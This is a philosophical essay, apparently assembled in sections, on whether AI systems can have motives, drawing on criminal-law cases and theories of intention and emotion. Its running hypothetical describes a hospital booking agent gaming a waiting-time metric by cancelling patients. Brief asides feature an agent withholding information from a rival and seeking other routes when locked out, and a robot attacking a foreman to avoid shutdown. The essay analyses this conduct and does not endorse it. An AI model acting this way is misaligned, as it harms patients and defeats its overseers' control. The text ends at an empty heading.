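# Can an AI System Have a Motive? Programmed Objectives, Human Motives and the Law

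## What a motive is and what an AI system's objective is

A motive is what moves someone to act, such as jealousy, greed, compassion or the hope of an inheritance. People cite motives to explain and judge conduct. Detectives look for them and prosecutors present them to juries, although in most of criminal law guilt does not depend on motive. AI systems now do work that people used to do, and each system pursues an objective that somebody wrote, trained or typed into it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether such an objective is a motive, partly because the word "motive" has two meanings.

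Suppose a hospital has an AI agent manage its appointments and tells it to cut the average waiting time. The five patients on the list have waited 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 days, an average of 40. The agent cancels the appointment of the patient who has waited 100 days, which lowers the average to 25 but doesn't get anyone seen by a doctor sooner.

The choice of patient looks pointed. Cancelling the 10-day patient would have raised the average to 47.5, and cancelling the 40-day patient would have left it at 40. Of the five possible cancellations, only the one that hits the person who has waited longest brings the figure down at all. (Treating that person the same afternoon would also have left an average of 25, so the figure comes out the same for care as for cancellation.)

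A human clerk's motive for cancelling the appointment would usually be easy to identify. One clerk might cancel it out of spite after a quarrel with the patient. Another might have nothing against the patient but collect a bonus whenever the average drops below 30 days. A third might be told by a manager to "get that number down" and do it without another thought. That clerk's motive is harder to describe. Perhaps the clerk acted from obedience, from fear of losing the job, or from nothing we would call a motive. Although it has no job to lose, the booking agent looks most like this third clerk.

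### Motive, intention and reason

All of these clerks have the same intention. An intention is the settled aim of doing a particular thing, here cancelling this patient's appointment, and it stays the same whatever the reason for it. Rosenberg (2008), in *The Continued Relevance of the Irrelevance-of-Motive Maxim*, borrows an example from Sir James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge who wrote a history of English criminal law. A man puts a loaded pistol to another man's temple and fires. He plainly intends to kill, but the shot alone does not show why. He may want revenge or plunder, or he may be defending himself, fighting as a soldier in battle, or putting a dying man out of his agony.

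A killing can have two motives. In *R. v. Lewis* (1979), a Supreme Court of Canada case, a bomb mailed inside an electric kettle killed a married couple. The prosecution's theory was that the wife's father, displeased by the marriage, hired Lewis to build and mail the bomb. The evidence allowed an inference that Lewis did it for money. Lewis admitted mailing the kettle but denied knowing what was in it. He appealed his conviction, arguing that the trial judge had neither defined motive nor directed the jury about it, but the court dismissed his appeal. WestlawNext Canada's *Word of the Week* quotes the court's distinction between intent, the exercise of will "to use particular means to produce a particular result", and motive, "that which precedes and induces the exercise of the will".

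A person intends the steps of a plan as well as its end. Stephen illustrated this with an English trial of 1722. A man named Coke had got another man, Woodburne, to attack a victim with a billhook, and Woodburne struck seven blows to the head and face. They were charged with wounding with intent to maim and disfigure, and Coke argued in his defence that he had meant to murder the victim, not disfigure him. The judge told the jury to ask whether the attackers had intended the cuts as the means of killing him. By the same reasoning, the clerk who says "I only wanted the average down" still intended the cancellation.

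A person can intend a result without desiring it. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes an English judgment that treats intent as a decision to bring something about, "no matter whether the accused desired that consequence of his act or not". Güver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, points out that a dieter can both want a burger for lunch and want not to have one, but cannot intend both, because an intention settles what the person will do. A person can therefore have a motive without forming the intention to act on it. Güver's example, from a 1916 article, is a woman who has a motive to kill her rich, disabled husband but never intends to.

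It is less clear whether there can be an intention with no motive at all. Güver thinks it is at least possible, and gives the example of people who doodle during a lecture. They control the pen and doodle intentionally, but have no purpose in doing so. Others have held that an act without a motive would be purposeless, and seem to treat that as a reason to think there can be no such act. If there can be an intention without a motive, someone could accept that the booking agent meant to cancel the appointment but deny that it had any motive for doing so.

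"Reason" is the broadest of the three words. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, the considerations a person ought to have acted on, from motivating reasons, the ones the person did act on. The patient's hundred days on the list were a normative reason to offer the patient the next free slot. The bonus was the clerk's motivating reason for doing the opposite. Motives are motivating reasons, but some motivating reasons are not motives. Güver borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone sees a face at the window and shrieks. Fear explains the shriek, but it would be odd to call fear the motive. It would not be odd if the same person had run away to escape a danger.

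An answer to "why did that happen?" may therefore not mention a motive. Rosenberg gives the example of a billiard ball dropping into a pocket. Masses, velocities and positions explain it completely, and nobody asks what the ball was trying to achieve. An engineer could explain the cancelled appointment in the same way, by tracing the computation through the machine. That explanation might be entirely correct, and an explanation in terms of what the agent was trying to achieve might also be true.

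### The two senses of motive

Criminal law texts use "motive" in two ways. Güver takes the distinction from a standard English textbook by David Ormerod and Karl Laird, where a motive may be an emotion "such as jealousy or greed" or the person's ultimate objective. A mother who kills her son out of compassion has a motive in the first sense, and a burglar who enters a building to steal has one in the second.

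The mother in that pair comes from a real case, *Inglis*. Her son had fallen out of a moving ambulance and lay in a coma. Doctors were hopeful at first, but she could not bear his condition and injected him with a fatal dose of heroin. The court convicted her of murder because she intended to kill him, and her merciful motive made no difference to the verdict.

Legal theorists have built a theory on each sense. Güver calls the theory that starts from emotion the Separation Thesis. On this view, motives and intentions differ in kind. Intentions are conscious and purposeful, while motives are feelings or character traits that produce intentions, roughly as causes produce effects. The motive explains why the person acted, and the intention determines what the act was. According to the Connection Thesis, a motive is itself an intention, directed at a further aim. John Salmond, a jurist of the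 early twentieth century, distinguished the "immediate intent" that matches the criminal act from the "ulterior intent" for the sake of which the person does it, and called the latter the "motive".

Salmond defined burglary as breaking into a dwelling by night with intent to commit a felony there. If an ulterior intent is a motive, then the definition of burglary includes a motive. The American scholar Jerome Hall thought this was confused. According to Rosenberg, Hall pointed out that a burglar breaks the window to enter, enters to steal, steals to get money, and wants the money to buy things, and that nothing useful comes of picking out one of these steps and renaming it. Rosenberg adds that a burglar commits burglary whether he is hungry or wants adventure.

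Glanville Williams, another defender of the Connection Thesis, accepted the chain. A man pulls the trigger so that the bullet will enter his victim, so that the victim will die, so that the victim will be out of the way, and each intention is the motive for the one before it. On this view nothing is a motive in itself, only a motive *for* some earlier step. Rosenberg rejects this view and argues from two imaginary statutes. One defines murder as purposely causing a death, and the other defines it as performing a bodily act with the intention of causing a death, where the death follows. Both cover the same killings, but on Williams's definition motive is part of the second crime and not of the first.

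That is a good objection for Rosenberg's purpose, which is to defend the old maxim that motive is irrelevant to guilt. It has less force outside that debate, because in ordinary speech "why did he break the window?" and "why did he go in?" are different questions, and people accept that they have different answers.

Hall himself separates motive from intention without treating motive as a blind cause. For Hall a motive is a person's ground for acting, and he endorsed a description of it as the "subjective effect and its accompanying emotion" that the person wishes to produce in himself. Rosenberg defends this account with the example of revenge. When a man kills for revenge, "getting revenge" is what the death means to him, not a further event that he expects to follow it. The spiteful clerk fits the account well, because getting even is how the clerk sees the patient's loss of the appointment.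 In the bonus case, the two senses of motive refer to different things. The payment is a further event, which the Connection Thesis would call the motive, and greed is what makes the payment attractive.

The booking agent sends a cancellation to remove the patient from the list. It does this to lower the average, and it lowers the average to do what the hospital asked. On the Connection Thesis, lowering the average is a possible motive for the cancellation. The Separation Thesis requires a feeling or trait that set the sequence going, and the example includes neither. Hall's version is stricter still, because the lower average must mean something to someone. Courts have not always kept the theories apart. In *Lewis*, the Supreme Court of Canada used the phrase "precedes and induces", which sounds like the Separation Thesis, but it also drew on Williams in the same discussion of motive. Güver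 argues that both senses describe one thing, a "focal desire", in which case there would be no need to choose between the theses.

### Where an AI system's objective can sit

Saying that the agent cancelled the appointment to lower the average assumes that lowering the average was its objective. "Objective" can mean an encoded objective, which is whatever people build or tell a system to achieve. People can encode it as a scoring formula, a training reward or a written instruction. The word can also mean a pursued goal, which is the outcome the system's behaviour actually steers towards and may differ from the encoded objective. In a trained model, the pursued goal comes from what the model has learned.

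The simplest case is a formula that a programmer writes by hand. A scheduling program works out the average wait that each possible change to the list would leave, and makes the change with the lowest result. If it can only cancel patients, it computes averages of 47.5, 45, 42.5, 40 and 25 for removing each of the five, and cancels the patient whose removal leaves 25. The program applies the formula every time it makes a decision. Anyone who can read the code can see what the formula rewards, and a programmer who rewrites it changes the program's behaviour at once. For example, if the formula still counted cancelled patients as waiting, the cancellation would leave the average at 40, so the program would have no reason to make it.

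A reward works earlier, during training. The system repeatedly attempts a task, a scoring process rates each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the system (its weights) so that behaviour like the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. When training ends, the reward stops, but the system keeps the habits it has formed. A booking agent trained on thousands of practice lists might cancel the hundred-day patient without calculating any average. Ashton notes that some learning methods, which engineers call model-free, never explicitly predict the results of an action. They still plan in a sense, because the rewards that followed earlier actions have shaped how the system values each situation.

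The designer usually chooses the reward, but not always in a form that anyone could write down. Ashton gives the example of image generators that are trained using two neural networks, one producing pictures and the other judging them. The second network in effect supplies the objective, which changes during training and is far too complicated to mean anything to the programmer. Other methods infer an objective from how people behave. In both cases, "the objective that someone wrote" is only a loose description.

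Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. AI 2027, a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, describes a model at this stage as having "reflexes" more than goals, so that it follows "Pleased to meet" with "you". Later training scores the model's answers and its performance on tasks. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a companion document to the scenario, describes how developers put some of their intentions into a written specification, which human or automated raters then use to score what the model does. Some of what the developers intended can be lost at every step, and the finished model's goal may differ from the reward that produced it.

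That learned goal exists only in the weights. No one wrote it in code, so people have to infer it from the model's behaviour or internal workings. It may also not be a single, consistent goal. Kokotajlo, writing about a more advanced future model, separates goals, which concern consequences, from principles such as honesty or keeping promises, which concern the action itself. A model might constantly weigh several goals against one another, or it might follow different goals in different circumstances. A booking agent could push the average down on an ordinary day but refuse to touch the list once a note says that a patient has cancer. Its "objective" would then be a summary of how it behaves under certain conditions.

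The last kind of objective is the instruction in a prompt, the text that a model receives when it starts work. The developer or the hospital may write standing instructions, and a member of staff may add a request. These instructions do not change the model's weights. They affect its behaviour because training has produced a model that responds to instructions, and only while the text is part of the model's input. Unlike a formula, an instruction needs interpretation. For example, "Cut the average waiting time" does not specify whose waiting counts. A formula includes only what is written into it, whereas current language models understand what people generally mean by such a request, in this case that the hospital wants patients to see a doctor sooner. Whether a particular model acts on that understanding depends on what it has learned.

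Most systems that companies now sell as AI agents are language models with tools attached, such as a calendar, email or a patient database. The model reads its instructions, takes an action, reads the result and continues until it marks the task complete. An agent like this usually involves three of the four kinds of objective: a reward from its training, a learned goal in its weights and an instruction in its prompt. If the agent uses a scheduling program, it may also involve the fourth, a hand-written formula, but only as part of that tool.

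The instruction explains why the agent was working on waiting times, just as the manager's order explained why the unthinking clerk was. But an order is not by itself the motive of the person who carries it out. People obey because they want the wages, fear the manager or believe in the hospital. The agent follows its instruction because of its training, which looks more like a cause of its behaviour than a further thing it wants. Anyone who thinks the agent has a motive must therefore say whether that motive lies in the prompt or in the trained weights.

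There are three main views on whether the booking agent has a motive. The first is that a motive requires feeling, so an agent that feels nothing has only an objective. The second is that a goal that guides conduct is a motive, with or without feeling. The third is that the motive belongs to the people who built the system or set it to work, and the system's objective is only evidence of what they wanted.

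## The view that there is no motive without feeling

People who think that a motive requires feeling would distinguish the spiteful clerk from the booking agent, although both cancelled the same appointment. The clerk was angry with the patient. The agent had an objective that explains the cancellation, but they would not call it a motive, just as they would not call gravity a river's motive for running downhill. They have two arguments, one about what an emotion is and the other about whose objective the system is pursuing.

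### The argument from emotion

This argument takes "motive" in the sense that covers jealousy and greed. In its strongest form it runs:

1. To explain an act by its motive is to name an emotion that moved the agent to do it.
2. An emotion is more than beliefs and a goal, because it also includes felt arousal and a concern for someone, often oneself.
3. A system can pursue an objective with nothing more than beliefs and a goal.
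4. Therefore pursuing an objective does not give a system a motive.

The conclusion is compatible with a system that pursues an objective and also has feelings. Whether current models have anything like feelings is a question for experiments.

The argument depends mainly on Premise 2. The entry *Emotion* (2018) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear and judges it to be dangerous. The hiker's heart speeds up, jaw drops and attention narrows to the bear, and the hiker has an unpleasant feeling and an urge to run. Theorists disagree about which of these make the state fear. Some identify an emotion with the feeling, some with the evaluation ("this is dangerous") and some with the urge to act. Premise 2 is true by definition only for those who choose the feeling. Everyone else needs some evidence that feeling contributes something that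 an evaluation and an urge could not provide without it.

Jealousy and greed both divide into five components, and an objective can reproduce some of them better than others.

| Component | Jealousy | Greed | What a system with an objective can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | A rival is winning over someone close to me | There is more to get | Information about the same facts |
| Appraisal | This threatens the bond and my place in it | What I have is not enough | A score that rates one situation below another |
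| Felt arousal | Hurt, often with anger and fear | Excitement or unease, sometimes very little | Nothing that the objective itself provides |
| Desire | To keep the bond and see off the rival | To have more, with no stopping point | A goal that steers what it does |
| Concern for oneself | I should come first | The things should be mine | A formula that counts what goes to the system |

Greed is the easier motive to reproduce. Güver describes a burglar who steals out of a desire to amass possessions and so acts from greed. If the same burglar believed that the property was rightfully his, he might think he was acting from righteousness. The two cases differ in what the burglar wants, and a formula can express wanting more of something. Engineers speak of unbounded maximisation when every further unit counts, however many there already are.

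The booking agent can look greedy in this way. Suppose the hospital tells it to cut the average wait as far as possible. Once the hundred-day patient is gone, cancelling the 40-day, 30-day and 20-day patients in turn lowers the average from 25 days to 20, then 15, then 10. Four of the five patients have now lost their appointments, and the agent stops only because an empty list has no average. If the hospital had asked for an average below 30 days, the agent could have stopped after one cancellation. The agent's behaviour resembles the insatiability that people condemn in a greedy person, but it comes from the words "as far as possible", which the hospital can delete from the instruction.

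A greedy person also wants to *have* the money. A trading program that maximises profit pays the profit into its owner's account. A programmer could give the program its own account and write a formula that counted only that balance, but "mine" would then be just a label for the balance. To show that the program was concerned for itself, we would also need to show that a larger balance was good for it in some way.

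Jealousy is harder to reproduce because it requires other people. According to *Jealousy in Dogs*, most theorists agree that it involves a triangle, in which a rival threatens an important relationship. Many have also assumed that it requires some sophisticated abilities, such as judging what the rival means for one's self-esteem. *An Experimental Test of Jealousy's Evolved Function* describes an evolutionary account in which a person perceives a threat to a valued relationship or position, the perception activates the emotion, and the emotion then motivates behaviour that counters the threat.

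Suppose the hospital installs a second booking agent, lets the receptionists choose between the two, and scores each agent by its share of their requests. The original agent might learn to track which receptionists are using it less, answer them faster, and keep useful information from its competitor. As in jealousy, there are three parties, one of them a rival, and the agent is countering a threat to its position. But the agent has no bond with the receptionists. If the hospital replaced them all overnight with others who sent just as many requests, the agent's score would be the same, whereas a jealous husband would not be consoled by an equally good wife. A programmer could write one particular receptionist into the scoring formula so that no substitute would count. The agent would then treat her as irreplaceable, and the main difference from human jealousy would be that the agent felt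 no hurt.

Two husbands might both want a rival gone and behave in the same way, one because he is jealous and the other because he has worked out that he can't pay the mortgage alone. *Challenges for the Dynamic Functional Model of Jealousy* (2018), a commentary on a psychological model of jealousy, argues that a theory needs "additional resources" to tell emotional motivation apart from other motivation toward the same goal. Describing the husbands only by their goal leaves out the difference we would be asking about if we asked for their motives.

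### What a goal leaves unexplained

Defenders of premise 2 can also point to actions that goals explain poorly. On a common model that goes back to David Hume, a desire and a belief together explain every intentional action. John, for example, presses a switch because he wants light and believes that pressing the switch will produce it. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (Scarantino and Nielsen, 2015) discusses actions that the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse proposed as exceptions, such as kicking a door in anger, jumping up and down for joy, and gouging holes in a hated person's picture. Hursthouse thought that people usually do these things on purpose but not as a means to anything. In the paper's example, Jane gouges holes in a picture of her enemy Joan but need not believe that she is harming Joan. Jane is in the grip of hatred, which Hursthouse thought explains her action as well as anything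 could.

Followers of Hume have tried to supply the missing belief. Michael Smith suggested that Jane wants to gouge the picture and believes that she can do so by doing what she is doing. He conceded that this was "distinctly unsatisfying", since it doesn't explain why anyone would want such a thing, and used the hatred to explain the desire. Peter Goldie thought that Jane really wants to scratch out Joan's own eyes. On his account, civilised restraint prevents her, so she imagines doing it, and the picture stands in for Joan. Scarantino and Nielsen answer that Jane could imagine it and leave the picture alone. They add that a man who kicks a table in anger may not be acting out a wish about anybody, and Goldie accepted that the emotion alone may explain such cases.

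Defacing the patient's photograph would not help a booking agent minimise an average. But the spiteful clerk might do it, and the defaced photograph would be good evidence of spite.

Outbursts therefore suggest that some human motives involve more than a belief and a goal, but it is less clear that the extra ingredient is feeling. The philosopher Sabine Döring holds that it is, and that an emotion moves us because of how it feels. Scarantino and Nielsen reject this account of outbursts. They treat emotions as prioritised action tendencies, roughly urges that are about something and take precedence over whatever else the person is doing. On their view, some outbursts pursue the emotion's goal, while in others the person redirects the urge, much as animals do when something blocks a drive or two drives conflict. An engineer could presumably build a process that interrupts all the others when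 it detects a certain event, and that description doesn't require the machine to feel anything.

Emotions also make people act against their own interests. *Jealousy in Dogs* puts jealousy third among the leading causes of non-accidental homicide across cultures. A man who kills his wife out of jealousy destroys the relationship that, on the evolutionary account, jealousy exists to protect, and he will probably go to prison. The goal of keeping his wife cannot explain the killing. Even if another goal, such as punishing her, outweighed everything else for a few minutes, we would still want to know why it did so that evening and not the week before, and the obvious answer is that he was in a rage. The booking agent's cancellation also defeats a purpose, but that purpose is the hospital's, and the cancellation did improve the average the agent was set to improve.

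Fading over time is a poor test of emotion. A clerk who would have cancelled the appointment on Monday may be ashamed of the idea by Friday, while an objective usually has the same weight on both days. But not every emotion fades quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives anger as an example of one that does and grief as an example of one that lasts, and Buss (2014), in *Evolutionary Criteria for Basic Emotions*, notes that jealousy does not always come on rapidly or pass soon. A programmer could also make an objective fade. If the weight on a goal halved every week, a sixteenth of it would remain after four weeks, and the system's behaviour would die down as the clerk's does, although the cause would be a line of code rather than calming down.

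### Motives with little feeling

The most direct reply to the argument from emotion is to deny premise 1, that to name a motive is to name an emotion. Suppose a tax planner moves a client's income into the following year to save the client £3,000. The planner may feel only boredom, which ordinary speakers don't agree on calling an emotion, but "to save tax" is still a good answer to why the planner did it. On the prosecution's account of *Lewis*, the Canadian case of the bomb in the kettle, a father displeased with his daughter's marriage hired a man who wanted the money. The hired man may have built the bomb calmly, but that wouldn't mean he had no motive.

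Such people might have emotions that they don't feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia counts some emotions as unconscious and others, such as hostility, as dispositions, so someone could say that the hired killer is greedy by disposition. That would save premise 1 but contradict premise 2, that an emotion includes felt arousal. If unfelt greed is enough to give the killer a motive, then an absence of feeling does not rule out a motive in the machine.

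Güver goes further and argues that even when we name an emotion as someone's motive, the person is acting from a desire. To kill out of compassion is to kill from a desire to end someone's suffering, and to run away in fear is to act from a desire to escape. Where an emotion produces behaviour without such a desire, we don't usually call the emotion a motive. A widow who sobs is expressing her grief, and it would be strange to call grief her motive. If kicking a door is like sobbing, it has no motive on Güver's account, and some of the outbursts on Hursthouse's list are poor evidence about what motives are. This probably isn't true of all of them, since most people would accept hatred as Jane's motive for attacking the picture.

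The 1916 article that supplied Güver's example of the rich man's wife also held that a psychopath may intend to kill and yet have no motive. This would support premise 1 if the motive were missing because the feeling was missing. But Güver finds the example hard to make sense of, because the killer would have to be able to say truthfully that he had no further desire. Such a killer would lack an aim, which the booking agent has.

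The argument is still partly right. A system with nothing but an objective cannot act from spite, jealousy or compassion, if those words name states that people feel. That could matter where a law names an emotion, as German law does in listing greed among the features that make a killing murder, although greed is also the emotion that an objective most resembles. The hired killer also still differs from the booking agent, because he would have minded if the money had not come, even if he felt nothing as he worked. Perhaps a motive requires someone who can care how things turn out, even if they feel very little when they act.

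### The argument from ownership

An argument about caring need not mention emotion at all:

1. An aim is an agent's motive only if the aim is the agent's own.
2. An aim is not an agent's own if other people put it there, or if nothing is at stake for the agent in whether it succeeds.
3. People put an AI system's objective there, and the system loses nothing if it fails.
4. Therefore the objective is not the system's motive.

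The hired killer is not a counterexample to this, because he keeps the fee. The booking agent, by contrast, neither gains nor loses anything whether the average falls to 25 days or rises to 60.

The best-known support for the idea that a machine's aims belong to other people comes from the American philosopher John Searle. It concerns "intentionality", a philosopher's term for being about something. The term covers much more than intentions, since a belief about the weather has intentionality and so does a desire for water. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle compares three remarks. One person, who has drunk nothing all day, says "I am thirsty", another says that the lawn is thirsty, and a third explains that the French words "j'ai grand soif" mean "I am very thirsty".

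The thirsty person has a desire to drink, which Searle calls intrinsic intentionality (other philosophers say "original"). The lawn has no desire, but we speak as if it were thirsty because it is in a condition in which a person would be. Searle insists that this "as-if" intentionality is not a kind of intentionality. The French sentence has meaning only because French speakers use it that way, and the same words could have meant something else or nothing. Its intentionality is derived, like that of a map of California.

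On Searle's account, a machine's purposes are not derived merely because people built it. He defines derived intentionality by how people use or regard a thing. If travellers found a rock that had weathered into the outline of California and navigated by it, the rock would be a map even though nobody made it.

By that test, the hospital's instruction to the booking agent has derived intentionality, because "Cut the average waiting time" gets its meaning from how English speakers use the words. The goal the agent pursues does not depend on people in the same way. A map that nobody could use as a map would represent nothing, but the agent would go on cancelling appointments even if everyone at the hospital forgot what it was for. Searle still would not conclude that the agent has a real aim. He says that his thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature and that his carburettor "knows" when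 to enrich the mixture, and he counts both as harmless as-if talk. He would presumably say the same about the agent's "trying" to lower the average.

Searle is strict because, he argues, taking as-if descriptions literally would mean that everything in the universe has a mind. A dropped stone would want to reach the centre of the earth and would follow the rule *s* = ½*gt*² (the distance fallen is half the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by the square of the time). This is a good objection to anyone who treats every regularity as an aim, but someone could also require adjustment to obstacles. A stone stops when it lands on a table, whereas the booking agent, if locked out of the cancellation screen, may email the patient instead. Searle's other example, the gut, is harder to exclude this way because it does adjust to circumstances. A pharmacology article described it as "highly intelligent"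 because it senses what food contains and changes how fast it moves the food along.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi attacked a related distinction in a 2014 exchange with Searle in The New York Review of Books. Floridi pointed out that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the creature that eats it, and that sand never counts. Searle answered that the information in books and computers exists only relative to observers and depends on conscious minds. Floridi himself said in the same letter that digital systems cannot think or know. Still, a learned goal looks rather like food in this respect, because it depends on both the people who chose the reward and what the weights do, and interpretation alone would not turn a wall clock into a booking agent.

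Searle denies that a machine's conduct has any real aim behind it because, as he argued in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), intentionality in people and animals comes from causal features of the brain. His later book adds that we can fully understand other mental notions only through their relation to consciousness. The argument from ownership was meant to avoid relying on feeling, but its most famous supporter brings consciousness back in.

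*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent research and finds no strong evidence that language models and other AI systems genuinely have the intentionality, or the forms of agency, that people attribute to them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues accept that it can be practical to say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, but they read this stance as assuming nothing about what the program really is.

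The philosophers whom Freire and colleagues review disagree. Montemayor argued that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had no communicative intentions because it lacked communicative goals or motivations and could not take part in joint activity. Attah replied that models may have such intentions in the weak sense of having "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". Grindrod argued that a model's words really are about things, because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. Freire and colleagues answer that the words could be about things even if the model does not do the mapping intentionally.

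This gives the argument from ownership less support than it might seem to. Montemayor's reasoning cannot help much, because it takes the absence of motivations as a premise. Much of the debate is also about what a model means by its words, whereas the question about the booking agent is what it is aiming at when it cancels an appointment. Freire and colleagues call systems that act "agentic tools", which can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while their objectives and limits remain grounded in human design and use. They therefore accept that such systems pursue goals, without assuming human-like intentions or motivations.

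### Borrowed desires and missing stakes

One reply to the argument from ownership is that an aim can come from outside an agent and still be the agent's own. Evolution gave people thirst, and nobody chooses to be thirsty, yet Searle uses thirst as his model of a desire that is really one's own. He also discusses green plants, which turn their leaves towards the sun. The trait helps them to survive, but they do not turn in order to survive. Similarly, someone who wants a slice of cake wants the cake, not the calories that made a sweet tooth useful to distant ancestors.

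A daughter whose parents raise her to take over the family pharmacy may come to want exactly what they hoped she would want, and the desire is still hers. A defender of the argument could object that evolution, unlike engineers and hospital managers, has no purposes of its own, but the daughter's parents do. Lawyers can make a similar reply, since legal intent need not have originated with the person who has it. The claim in premise 2 about other people putting an aim there is therefore false as it stands.

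A narrower claim survives, which is that an aim other people can replace with a sentence seems to belong to them rather than to the agent, much as an order is not by itself the motive of the clerk who carries it out. If the hospital changes the prompt so that the agent has to shorten appointments and leave the waiting list alone, the agent may simply do that. The pharmacist's daughter cannot change what she wants so easily. This counts against treating the instruction as the agent's motive, but much less against treating a goal that training has left in the weights as one, since that goal may persist when the instructions change and may not be what anyone wanted.

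According to the other half of premise 2, an aim is not an agent's own if nothing is at stake for the agent. In discussing moral judgement, Freire and colleagues similarly contrast people, whose moral decisions affect their own lives, with language models, whose decisions would not. But people often act for the sake of things that cannot affect them. A dying woman who leaves her house to a school that she will never see open has a motive, although she will gain nothing. The natural answer is that the school matters to her now. If so, having something at stake must mean caring about the outcome, and we cannot tell whether the booking agent cares from the fact that it gains nothing.

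Some philosophers and scientists would look for stakes in the body. Freire and colleagues describe approaches to consciousness that emphasise metabolism and self-maintenance. An animal that fails to feed itself dies, while the booking agent does nothing to keep its own servers running. This is a real difference, but bacteria also maintain themselves, and few people would credit them with motives. Low scores in training lead to changes in an AI system's weights, and a hospital may replace an agent that performs badly. These consequences are losses for the agent only if it feels like something to the agent when things go badly for it.

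Premise 3 therefore depends on whether the system has experiences. The surveys that Freire and colleagues cite support the premise. In 2020, about 3% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers' median estimate was a 1% chance that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024, but a 25% chance that one would exist by 2034. Searle credits his dog with thirst because it behaves as if thirsty and has a body that works much as ours does. A booking agent can produce the relevant behaviour, but it has no such body. Even so, Searle admits he cannot prove that his computer is unconscious.

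In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Searle wrote that computers rising up to kill us were not a real danger, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He said that behaviour is enough if we want a computer to fly an aeroplane, but that malicious motivation has to be real, and it cannot be real without consciousness. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes these passages and replies that the danger lies in what the machines do, whether or not they are conscious.

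Hibbard can accept every premise of both arguments and still be right about the danger, as an example from Searle's own book helps to show. Searle imagines engineers replacing conscious, miserable factory robots with robots that behave in exactly the same way but feel nothing, and he finds the story coherent. If one of the miserable robots would have attacked the foreman, its replacement would attack him too.

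## The view that a goal which steers conduct is a motive

If a robot that felt nothing attacked a factory foreman, the factory's owners would still ask why. The right answer might be "to stop him switching it off", and knowing that would help them work out who else was in danger. Some people would call such an aim a motive. Several accounts of desire and motivation support this view, although only some concern machines.

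### Motives as focal desires

Güver holds that desires are dispositions, as fragility is. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard, because it would break readily if something hit it. A desire shows itself in behaviour aimed at satisfying it, which can take many forms. A woman who wants ice cream may eat some, join a queue or take out her wallet. Her desire helps to cause these movements, as a motive would under the Separation Thesis, and gives them a purpose, as a motive would under the Connection Thesis.

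Not every disposition is a desire, since someone can be disposed to catch colds without wanting to catch one. A longing that no action could satisfy is not a desire either, so a person can want to die but can only wish never to have been born. Güver leaves feel out of the definition of desire, without denying that desires can have one, as a thirsty person's desire for a drink in the desert presumably does.

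People usually want one thing for the sake of another. Güver identifies the motive with the "focal desire", the outermost desire in this chain that actually guides what the person is doing and whose satisfaction completes it. A popular alternative identifies the motive with whatever the person wants for its own sake. Güver objects that hardly anyone wants ice cream for its own sake. A woman queuing for it may want to cool down, or to tell her partner about the new flavours, yet "to eat ice cream" is a good answer to why she is queuing. An athlete may want an Olympic medal partly to make her parents proud, but the medal is still what she is training for. Very general desires, such as the desire for a happy life, do little to direct specific actions like queuing.

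The focal desire can change partway through an action. Suppose two women in the queue reach into their bags for their wallets. One finds hers and pays, but the other can't find hers and begins to panic about having to block her bank cards and get a new passport. From then on, her motive for rummaging is to find the wallet, even if she buys an ice cream afterwards. For a moment the two women may be making the same movements with different motives.

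Güver claims that any emotion that can be a motive contains a desire we can specify. Someone who acts from admiration may want to seem praiseworthy to another person, and someone who acts from charity may want to share what they have. We name the mother's motive in *Inglis* by an emotion and the burglar's by an aim, but in both cases we mean a focal desire.

This helps with the two husbands who both wanted a rival gone, one from jealousy and the other because he couldn't pay the mortgage alone. The first husband's outermost desire is to keep his wife's love and the second's is to keep the house, so we can tell their motives apart without comparing how they feel. But even if every emotional motive contains a desire, it may contain other things too. The jealous husband is also hurt, and on a theory that leaves the hurt out of his motive, the hurt can only cause the motive or accompany it.

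### The booking agent's focal desire

Güver does not discuss machines, so this report extends the theory by applying it to the booking agent. The agent first needs a disposition that shows itself in goal-directed behaviour. Suppose the cancellation screen rejects its request. If the agent just keeps clicking the same button, we have little reason to think it has more than a habit. If it emails the patient and, when nobody replies, asks a receptionist to remove the name, its actions differ but would all lower the average, which fits Güver's description of a desire.

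The next step is to find the outermost desire that directed the cancellation. The aim of getting patients seen sooner did not direct it, which leaves lowering the average and doing what the hospital asked.

We could try to tell them apart by having the manager write, halfway through the task, that the hospital has dropped the target. If the agent carried on, lowering the average would seem to be its focal desire. If it stopped, it might have been lowering the average only because the hospital wanted it to. But the test isn't conclusive, because the manager's message might have replaced one goal with another, as the missing wallet did for the woman in the queue.

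The wallet case also suggests that the agent's motive does not necessarily change when its password expires and it starts looking for another way into the system. The woman's motive changed because losing her wallet mattered to her regardless of the ice cream. Regaining access would matter to the agent in that way only if it kept trying to get in after a colleague had brought the average down.

The definition fits some instructions better than others. If the hospital asks for an average below 30 days, reaching 25 completes the task. If it asks the agent to *keep* the average below 30 days, the task is never complete. People also have motives that can never be completed, such as staying healthy, so the difficulty comes from the idea of completion and isn't specific to machines.

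Anyone who accepts the extension must also credit the agent with intentions. Güver allows that there may be intentions without motives, but holds that an agent can act on a motive only through an intention. So someone who thought that the agent had a motive for cancelling the appointment could not also say that it did so unintentionally.

### Motives as parts of an architecture

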